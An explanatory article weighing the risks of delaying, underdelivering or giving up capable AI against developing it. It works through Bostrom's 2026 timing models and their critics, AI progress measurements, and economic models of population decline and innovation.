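# Is Failing to Develop Capable AI a Greater Risk than Developing It?

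## What counts as failing to develop capable AI

Capable AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Most writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Much of the writing about such systems concerns the harm they might do, including human extinction. But harm could also result if they come late, do less than people had counted on, or never come.

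*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a choice between two risky paths: developing superintelligence or going without it. Going without it avoids the risk from AI, but about 170,000 people still die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity still faces other threats to its survival, such as a new bioweapon. If superintelligence is developed, the AI itself could cause a catastrophe, though it might also remove most of the other dangers.

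The 170,000 figure is the total number of deaths, not an estimate of how many people AI would save. One of the main disputes is over how many of those deaths capable AI could prevent, and how soon.

### Three kinds of failure

Delay means that capable AI arrives later than it otherwise would. A government might choose to delay a finished system for a year while engineers test it. Delay can also happen without anyone choosing it, since a war could cut off the supply of advanced chips or the technical problems could prove harder than expected. Bostrom uses separate variables for the time until AGI becomes technically possible, which he thinks is hard to change much, and for any deliberate pause between that moment and wide release.

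About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If capable AI would have saved a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. If it would have saved hardly any in its first years, because new medicines still need trials and hospitals, the toll would be far smaller. The world as a whole recovers from a delay because the technology still arrives eventually, but the deaths in the meantime are permanent.

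A capability shortfall occurs when AI turns out to be weaker than people, markets or governments had relied on it being, so whether one occurs depends on what people expected. Suppose a health ministry stops training radiologists in 2027 because it expects software to read every scan by 2032, and the software arrives but still misses a class of tumours. The ministry then needs most of a decade to rebuild the profession, and patients suffer in the meantime. A neighbouring country with the same software and a full staff of radiologists has no crisis. The harm grows with how much people rely on the AI, and time and money can repair most of it.

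Most shortfalls are not deliberate, but some are. A regulator might limit how powerful the systems that firms sell can be, or a developer might remove abilities from a model before release, after customers had planned around the stronger version. The most extreme shortfall that nobody chooses is a technical dead end, in which no method ever produces capable AI.

Relinquishment is the outcome in which capable AI never exists because people gave it up. They may do so on purpose. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban under a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Relinquishment can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Bostrom describes a moratorium that begins as a short break for safety work and becomes permanent. This can happen through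 procrastination, with the people in charge setting a new restart date each time the old one arrives. It can also happen without any weakness of will if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, because they have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors will have the same reasons.

If governments signed a ten-year treaty banning the development of capable AI and renewed it nine times, each time out of ordinary caution, the ban would last a century. By then, nearly everyone who was alive at the signing would be dead, and nobody in office would have known a world without the ban. A later generation could still repeal it, so the loss would become final only if the ban were never lifted. But while it lasted, people would go without everything capable AI would have given them. For about the first ten years, nobody could have told this treaty from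 a temporary one.

Because of these differences, an argument about one case may not apply to another. Evidence that a year of testing does little harm doesn't support a treaty with no end date. Permanent stagnation would be terrible, but that is a reason to oppose a year of testing only if the year is likely to be extended.

### Background risk and transition risk

Developing capable AI and failing to develop it also expose people to danger at different times. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks, which Toby Ord calls transition risks in *The Precipice* (2020). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction to the timing of AI. A state risk, or background risk, comes from remaining in a vulnerable situation. For example, the chance of a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war accumulates for as long as people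 lack a defence. A transition risk comes once, in passing from one situation to another, and the standard example is the launch of the first superintelligence. McAleese expects total risk to stop rising after that launch, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can guard against the remaining risks.

The arithmetic is short. Call the chance of disaster per year the hazard rate, $h$. If it stays constant, the chance of disaster within $T$ years is

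$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

At an annual hazard rate of one in a thousand, background risk adds up to about 5% over fifty years and 9.5% over a century. A transition risk of 5% stays the same whether the launch happens next year or in 2076, unless work in the meantime lowers it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast background risk accumulates and how fast that work lowers the transition risk.

Ord estimates the combined risk to humanity's survival from all natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, at about 1 in 10 this century. McAleese guesses, very roughly, that each year of research on that problem lowers the AI risk by one percentage point. A year's exposure to natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes adds a risk of about one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. Even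 if this guess is badly off, natural hazards can't justify developing AI quickly. The case for doing so has to rest on dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, or on ordinary death.

Ordinary death is also a background risk, but to each person rather than to the species. Sixty-two million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, so the risk is roughly 0.75% per person per year, some 7,500 times the yearly natural risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement over AI timing starts from which of these two risks a writer has in mind.

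Not all of the risk from AI comes from the transition. Existing models can help someone attack a computer network, and that danger accumulates for as long as defences lag. Bostrom lists longer exposure to such uses among the possible downsides of a pause. He also allows that there may be a long run of releases rather than a single launch, in which case the transition would be gradual.

### Existential risk and whose interests count

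An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as such a loss, so by his definition a world that gave up capable AI forever could suffer an existential catastrophe without any visible disaster.

On a person-affecting view, the choice should depend only on its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The stakes are then the years those people have yet to live, which makes the 0.75% matter a great deal.

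On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, even if their existence depends on our choice. Extinction would then mean the loss of every generation that might have followed, so a small change in its probability can outweigh decades of delay.

### How fast AI is advancing in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long people typically take. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure, and at the time the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons on its largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to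 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.

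If AI development were reaching a technical dead end, progress should slow first, but the available measurements show it speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing return has yet appeared. This evidence covers only one company, which insisted that parts of it be blacked out. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive proof, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

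The trend in METR's time horizons deserves more trust than any particular estimate in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

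A harder objection is that the benchmark tasks leave out parts of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which would be about 12 minutes. METR's own update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

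Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report an average of 65% for the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the successors to these models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On this evidence, the public models are not yet capable AI in the sense defined above.

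That makes a capability shortfall a live possibility, since anyone who plans by the benchmark curve may be planning on too much. It is weak evidence for a dead end, though. In an earlier and smaller trial at Epoch, AI had failed every task, so even on messy real work the direction is up. (The tasks were not the same, and nobody should fit a curve to two points.)

Failure therefore now looks more likely to come from a deliberate delay than from a technical dead end. A dead end would require trends that have held or steepened for two years to break and stay broken. A few governments and companies could cause a delay by deciding to slow down, and proposals for doing so were circulating widely in 2026. Competition may well prevent any slowdown, however, and an unintended delay, for instance through war, remains possible. But if a delay would now mostly be deliberate, people can at least weigh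 its harms and benefits beforehand.

### The positions and the points of dispute

Some writers, including Bostrom in his paper on timing, hold that delay would lead to deaths among people now alive. Others worry more that civilisation as a whole, without capable AI, might succumb to some other danger or stop advancing. A separate fear is that AI will fall short of expectations after economies and public services have come to depend on its success. Other people consider advanced AI the greater danger. Some of them would stop its development, while others favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up.

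The disagreement is partly about facts: whether AI capability or human institutions limit the benefits, how much a delay would improve safety, and whether anyone can enforce a delay and later end it. The rest is about how much future generations count and how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of growth.

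## The case that delay costs the lives of people now alive

People who want AI to arrive soon often argue that slowing it down kills people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is a form of murder. His argument leaves out the people AI might kill. Barnett (2026) makes a calmer case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Barnett expects AI to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today, and thinks this is most of the justification anyone needs. Barnett also observes that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks for a justification in terms of the next few billion years.

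Whether delay would lead to more deaths overall depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how many it might cause. Bostrom includes both in one calculation in his February 2026 working paper on timing.

### The surgery analogy and the 97% figure

Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation on a patient with advanced heart disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents sometimes make, because a person who declines to play is safe, while people without superintelligence go on dying at a rate of 170,000 a day. Without the operation, the heart patient will probably live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds it adds many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how fast the disease is advancing, and whether a more skilful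 surgeon is likely to turn up soon.

The simplest version of the calculation allows only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom gives people now alive 40 more years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die of accidents and the like, but at that rate they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

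$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad x < 97.1\%.$$

At a 97% risk, the average person could expect 42 more years instead of 40. The threshold is this high because success would give people a life 35 times as long as the one they stand to lose. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

These percentages are for the chance that everybody dies. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of building one would be higher still.

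### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets $m_0 = 1/40$, or 2.5%, and $m_1 = 1/1400$. If safety work removes a fraction $g$ of the remaining risk each year, a launch at time $t$ ends in catastrophe with probability

$$p(t)=p_0e^{-rt},\qquad r=-\ln(1-g),$$

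where $p_0$ is the risk of launching today. A person's expected remaining life is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

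$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The same condition also works as a stopping rule: wait until the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r},$$

and then launch.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Then $r$ is 0.105 and the threshold $p^*$ is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. At that threshold, another year of safety work would lower the risk by just under two percentage points, which would roughly offset the loss from another year of ordinary deaths. A planner who starts with a 5% risk is already below the threshold and should launch at once. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 8 months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

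| Safety progress per year | Risk at which waiting ends | Best wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader spotted the slip, and the formula confirms the higher number.)

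Slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch, for different reasons. When safety improves by only 1% a year, a decade of waiting removes less than a tenth of the risk while a fifth of the population dies, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is enormous. When safety improves by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it, but only briefly, because little risk remains after two years. Long waits make sense at rates in between, or when catastrophe is almost certain at the start. With no progress, $r$ is zero and the threshold returns to 97%.

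Repeating this calculation every year need not delay the launch for ever, although a critic on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, worried that it would. The stopping rule depends on the current risk, which keeps falling towards the threshold as long as safety work continues, so a planner who needs three years today will need two next year.

A figure like "8 months" looks more precise than it is, though. Starting from a 20% risk, launching at once gives 1,120 expected years and the optimal wait gives 1,121. Waiting five years gives 1,094, and by then the risk has fallen to 12%. So a five-year delay would reduce life expectancy by about 2% and the chance that everyone dies by two fifths. Anyone who puts even a little value on humanity's survival, beyond their own remaining years, would probably accept that delay.

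The model also overstates the death rate. Real deaths cluster in old age, but the model spreads them evenly, so a 40-year average requires 2.5% of people to die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75%. We can use that figure in the stopping rule, which still holds if death rates change over time, provided $m_0$ is the rate at the moment of the decision. With safety improving by 10% a year, the threshold then drops from 18.6% to 6%, and the best wait from a 20% risk grows from 8 months to about 11 years. (The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the people now alive are getting older and their death rate will rise.) From a 5% risk, it would still be best to launch at once. The basic argument still holds with the real death rate, but it no longer supports very short waits at moderate risk.

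### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds several complications, each built on the last. The waits below again assume that safety improves by 10% a year.

| Model | Best wait from 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

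Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years and an ordinary 40-year life about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. The now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also favors a much later launch when safety progress is slow. With a 50% risk and progress of 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

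If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry. But this effect has a limit, because even an infinitely good future is worth nothing to someone who dies in the launch. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, no improvement in quality of life can justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%. When people expect a much better life after the launch, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward instead of delaying it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

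Few people would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion by valuing a life of $x$ (discounted, quality-adjusted) years at $x^{0.74}$, so each added year counts for a little less than the one before. He takes the exponent from research in health economics. Risk aversion makes the waits somewhat longer, but a planner who starts at a 50% risk still launches once it falls to about 21%.

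### Who gains from hurrying

So far the calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying, but the stopping rule can also be applied to individuals, with very different results. If safety improves by 10% a year, a patient with a yearly death rate of 10% should, on life expectancy alone, want a launch as soon as the risk is below 48%. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assigns to everyone after a successful launch. They gain nothing from an earlier launch and should wait while safety improves, at least until age starts to make waiting dangerous.

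Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off (prioritarianism) should favour an earlier launch. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

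One view of fairness, however, supports a much later launch. It holds that perhaps someone who reaches seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it, so the young stand to lose most from a failed launch. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would largely remove. Even now, he notes, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

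### Why the best pause comes late

Bostrom expects safety to improve in a burst once capable AI exists, rather than at the steady pace assumed in the models so far. Until then, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and theory. Afterwards, they can study the capable system itself, run it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting gains a "safety windfall". In his model, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after capable AI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

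At these rates, a 20% risk falls to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, and five more years of decline at 5% a year would lower it only to 8%. So if capable AI were ready today, the best pause before releasing it widely would be under 4 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

The windfall is also a reason to reach capable AI sooner. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose capable AI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, and the risk today is 20%. If planners could choose the pace, the best plan would be to develop it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk today were 95%, the best plan would be to take the full five years and then pause for five more.

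The rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions, and the advice depends heavily on them. If the finished system were no easier to make safe than its predecessors, the only reason left to hurry towards it would be the deaths and the years of better life lost while waiting.

Background mortality matters less here than in the basic model, because most of the safety gains come early and discounting already limits how long anyone should wait. Bostrom considers a case in which the ordinary death rate falls to 1/1400 as soon as capable AI exists. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is still 1.3 years, but if it is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the death rate doubles instead, the best pause for a 20% starting risk shrinks to under 7 months. He thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because nearly capable systems could help people make bioweapons or destabilise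 relations between countries, while new medicines would still need clinical trials.

Developers also learn from safety work how dangerous a system is, so the last of these models adds tests. The planner starts with seven possible values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and considers them equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, and its probability of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so one pass is weak evidence, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly.

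When planners can test a system, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. In one scenario, with capable AI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, with capable AI ready now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is worthwhile in both, because planners launch sooner when the results are good and hold back when they're bad. But Bostrom stresses that this only works if the people in charge will hold back a system that fails.

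Bostrom concludes that long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither quick nor negligible. Otherwise he favours moving fast towards capable AI and being ready to slow down just before wide release. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when capable AI arrives, a badly run pause could backfire, and the paper leaves the effects on future generations to later work.

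### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

Much of the argument on LessWrong was about the 97% figure. One critic cited footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. On that reading, the critic pointed out, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal horrible. And anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, since the surviving 3% could at least have children.

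Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. The model leaves out how the years are distributed and the fact that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects centuries. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the totals are the same. The critic answered that the same equivalence applies to Bostrom's later models, with smaller percentages.

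The two deals give the same expected life-years, so the critic has a good argument that life expectancy can't be all that matters, even to someone who thinks only of people now alive. The argument most weakens the 97% figure, which Bostrom doesn't defend as a guide to action, but it also affects the later results. In the version with risk aversion, the planner who starts at 50% launches at a risk of about 21%, which is equivalent to about 1.7 billion deaths on the reading in footnote 21.

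### If success doesn't bring very long lives

All of these results assume that a successful launch immediately brings radical life extension to everyone. Commenters asked why the figure was 1,400 years and not a million, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. He added that in the fuller models, which include discounting and risk aversion, even lifespans of a billion years would not make an immediate launch the best choice in every reasonable case.

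The case for haste requires radical life extension to be a real possibility, but not a likely one. Suppose a safe launch has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing. Expected life after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold is still 77%. The case is much weaker if the gain is reliable but modest. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, and safety improved by 10% a year, the best wait from a 20% risk would be nearly 11 years instead of 8 months.

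The argument also depends on the treatments reaching ordinary people. One commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get them. Averaged over everyone alive, their extra centuries come to about four hours per person, which would justify a risk of roughly 1 in 80,000. That is an extreme case, but rich countries could easily get the treatments decades before poor ones, and the poor are among the people Bostrom expects to gain most from an early launch. He mentions that some countries might benefit more than others but puts the question outside the paper's scope.

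Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the answer more than almost anything else in the paper. He gave no numbers in reply. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them), would be a reason to wait longer, but said that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

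### Children, consent and the survival of the world

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Kulveit compared ignoring these wishes to treating a patient's wishes as irrelevant to a decision about surgery.

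Bostrom answered each point. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that people also love their parents, who can't wait as long, and that the two concerns roughly cancel out. He said AI might help people understand a world that is already mostly mysterious to them. He accepted that wanting the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" put off. He also said that he wasn't claiming the paper's moral standpoint was correct. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what that part implies.

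The answer about children and parents may be right about which date each generation's death rates favour, but it seems incomplete. A parent who fears extinction worries about more than a child's life expectancy. Many parents also want grandchildren, and they have no corresponding wish for their own parents that would offset this.

Another reader tested how much such wishes would matter by supposing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety improves by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. People can still expect about 1,000 more years of life. The wait grows so much because, as with the five-year delay, life expectancy falls only slowly as it gets longer.

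Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the whole standpoint indefensible. He argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked humanity's existence for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on present amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change. Habryka accepted that governments favour the living, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

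In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about real preferences. He suggests that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would think you were crazy for asking rather than name even a 1% chance. Häggström has no survey to support this, but Bostrom has none showing that people would take the gamble, and the burden of proof surely falls on whoever proposes to take it for them.

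Häggström also points out that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should choose. Bostrom also expects that the processes that decide the outcome won't be fully legitimate.

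The surgery analogy supports Häggström's position. A surgeon needs the patient's consent however good the odds are, and developing capable AI would be an operation on eight billion people, including healthy twenty-year-olds who would do better to wait. If an ordinary operation fails, the patient's family survives, but a failure with AI could kill them too.

Häggström sees the paper's stated restriction to the interests of people now alive as a way to deny responsibility for reckless advice, and he dreads policymakers reading the paper. Kulveit expected people to quote it loosely to support acceleration despite its disclaimer about policy, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The wording makes loose quotation easier, because the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating, in that sentence, the title's limit to existing people.

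## The case that civilisation is in danger without capable AI

Bostrom's calculation counts the years that people now alive could gain from capable AI. Other writers fear for civilisation as a whole. Some expect progress to stop because the world will run short of people to make discoveries. Others expect a war, an engineered disease or a technology nobody has thought of yet to do permanent damage before a superintelligence exists to prevent it.

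### How a shrinking population could end growth

In many models of economic growth, living standards rise because people have ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, which isn't true of a tractor, so a single discovery can make everyone richer. A larger population has more ideas and so gets richer faster. Economists usually assume that the population in these models is steady or growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) worked out what happens if the population shrinks.

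Let $A$ be the stock of useful knowledge and $N$ the number of people. In Jones's simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population, which shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ each year:

$$\text{growth rate of }A=\alpha N,\qquad N=N_0e^{-\eta t}.$$

If $N$ were constant, growth would be too, and incomes would rise exponentially for ever. If $N$ falls at a rate $\eta$, the growth rate falls at the same rate. When $\eta$ is 1% a year, growth that starts at 1% falls to 0.37% after a century and 0.14% after two. Future growth then adds up to a finite amount, $g_0/\eta$, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate, and income levels off at $e^{g_0/\eta}$ times its present level. If both rates are 1%, income levels off at 2.7 times its present level.

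This version is generous, because ideas in it never get harder to find. Jones's second version divides the growth rate by $A^\beta$, so each advance makes the next one harder. Case studies suggest that $\beta$ is about 3, which means that once knowledge has doubled, the same number of people produce only an eighth of the growth. Income then levels off at

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}=(1+3)^{1/3}\approx 1.6$$

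times its present level. Another plausible choice of parameters gives 1.9. If the population shrinks by half a percent a year instead, income gets halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years. (Jones attaches those figures to a 1% decline, but his formula gives them for half a percent. At 1% it gives 49 to 73 years.)

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. A population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1% a year falls to about 360,000 after a thousand years. The problem is the continued decline, since a small but stable population keeps having new ideas, and its income rises without limit, though more and more slowly.

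Jones also considers a society that could raise its birth rate but delays. In his model, part of the value of an extra child is the ideas that child will have. Once growth has nearly stopped, those ideas are worth so little that even a perfectly wise planner would let the population dwindle. In Jones's calibration, this happens when productivity growth drops below 0.1% a year. On the simpler formula above, with the population declining by half a percent a year, growth would take roughly 165 to 235 years to slow that much, so the deadline for raising the birth rate is distant.

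### How long the decline might last

The model needs a population that keeps shrinking for centuries, for which demographers have no precedent. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write that humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. Using fertility data for 236 countries since 1950, they found a shared worldwide trend that peaked in 1978. Separate trends in each country now push fertility down, and 219 of them are negative, with none levelling off. Most of the fall has come in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and less schooling, which is hard to reconcile with the view that wealth is the cause.

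Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman. They expect East Asia to stay near 1, Latin America to settle around 1.2 and Northern Europe perhaps to hold at 1.5. They list slow growth among the main consequences. But they say that AI, or a growing share of people from high-fertility groups, could change all of this, and they warn against pretending to know what will happen.

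In an interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde estimated that the world's population will start to decline in 2055. The United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026). By either estimate, the population will keep growing for decades.

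### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years, the economy to shrink along with it, and innovation to "grind to a halt" until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. He argues that innovation can continue if people build cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too far, because machines can then replace the missing workers.

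How much innovation is left before the pause? Hanson supposes that the economy grows at its usual pace until the peak and then shrinks for ever, halving every $H$ years. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount over all future time, and innovation is proportional to that amount. An economy that kept growing, with doubling time $D$, would produce the same total in

$$T=D\log_2\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right)$$

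years. At 1.48 children per woman, the population halves every 60 years, so $T$ is about 43. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. If fertility settles at 1.68 the total is 92 years' worth, and at 1.05 it is 58. All the progress of the next several centuries would then amount to what people used to expect by the end of this one.

Hanson doubts that people will build human-level AI in that time, and he says that deliberately slowing AI makes it harder. His doubt now looks too pessimistic. METR's time horizons double every few months, and even if AI's performance on real work lags far behind its benchmark results, as Naam argues, sixty to ninety years of normal progress is a long time to close the gap. A five-year pause would still leave most of that time, but the ban described earlier, which lasts a century after nine cautious renewals,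 could use up all of it.

One of Hanson's readers objected that innovation should be measured per year of life lived, not per calendar year. If a demon slowed the whole universe to half speed, progress would take twice as long by the demon's clock, but nobody would have lost anything. By the reader's measure, a smaller population need not be worse off, because innovation and the total years lived fall together. I think the reader is right about the average quality of a life, but not about safety. The chance of an asteroid strike in a given year doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a civilisation that takes ten times as long to develop a defence is exposed to that risk for ten times as long.

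Another reader thought that Hanson had the causation backwards, because innovation made large populations possible, and that better institutions could get more ideas from a tenth as many people. That may be so, but Hanson replies that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

### Have low birth rates slowed growth so far?

The historical evidence is more encouraging than the models' predictions. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth from 1970 to 2020. Where the birth rate was one percentage point lower (one fewer birth per 100 people), later output per working-age adult was about 27% higher, and total output was no lower. Wages followed a similar pattern across areas of the United States. They favour the explanation that firms short of young workers invent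 and adopt machines to do the work. Countries with lower birth rates had more labour-saving patents, and NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) reports that a birth rate one point lower went with roughly 16% more productivity growth over thirty years.

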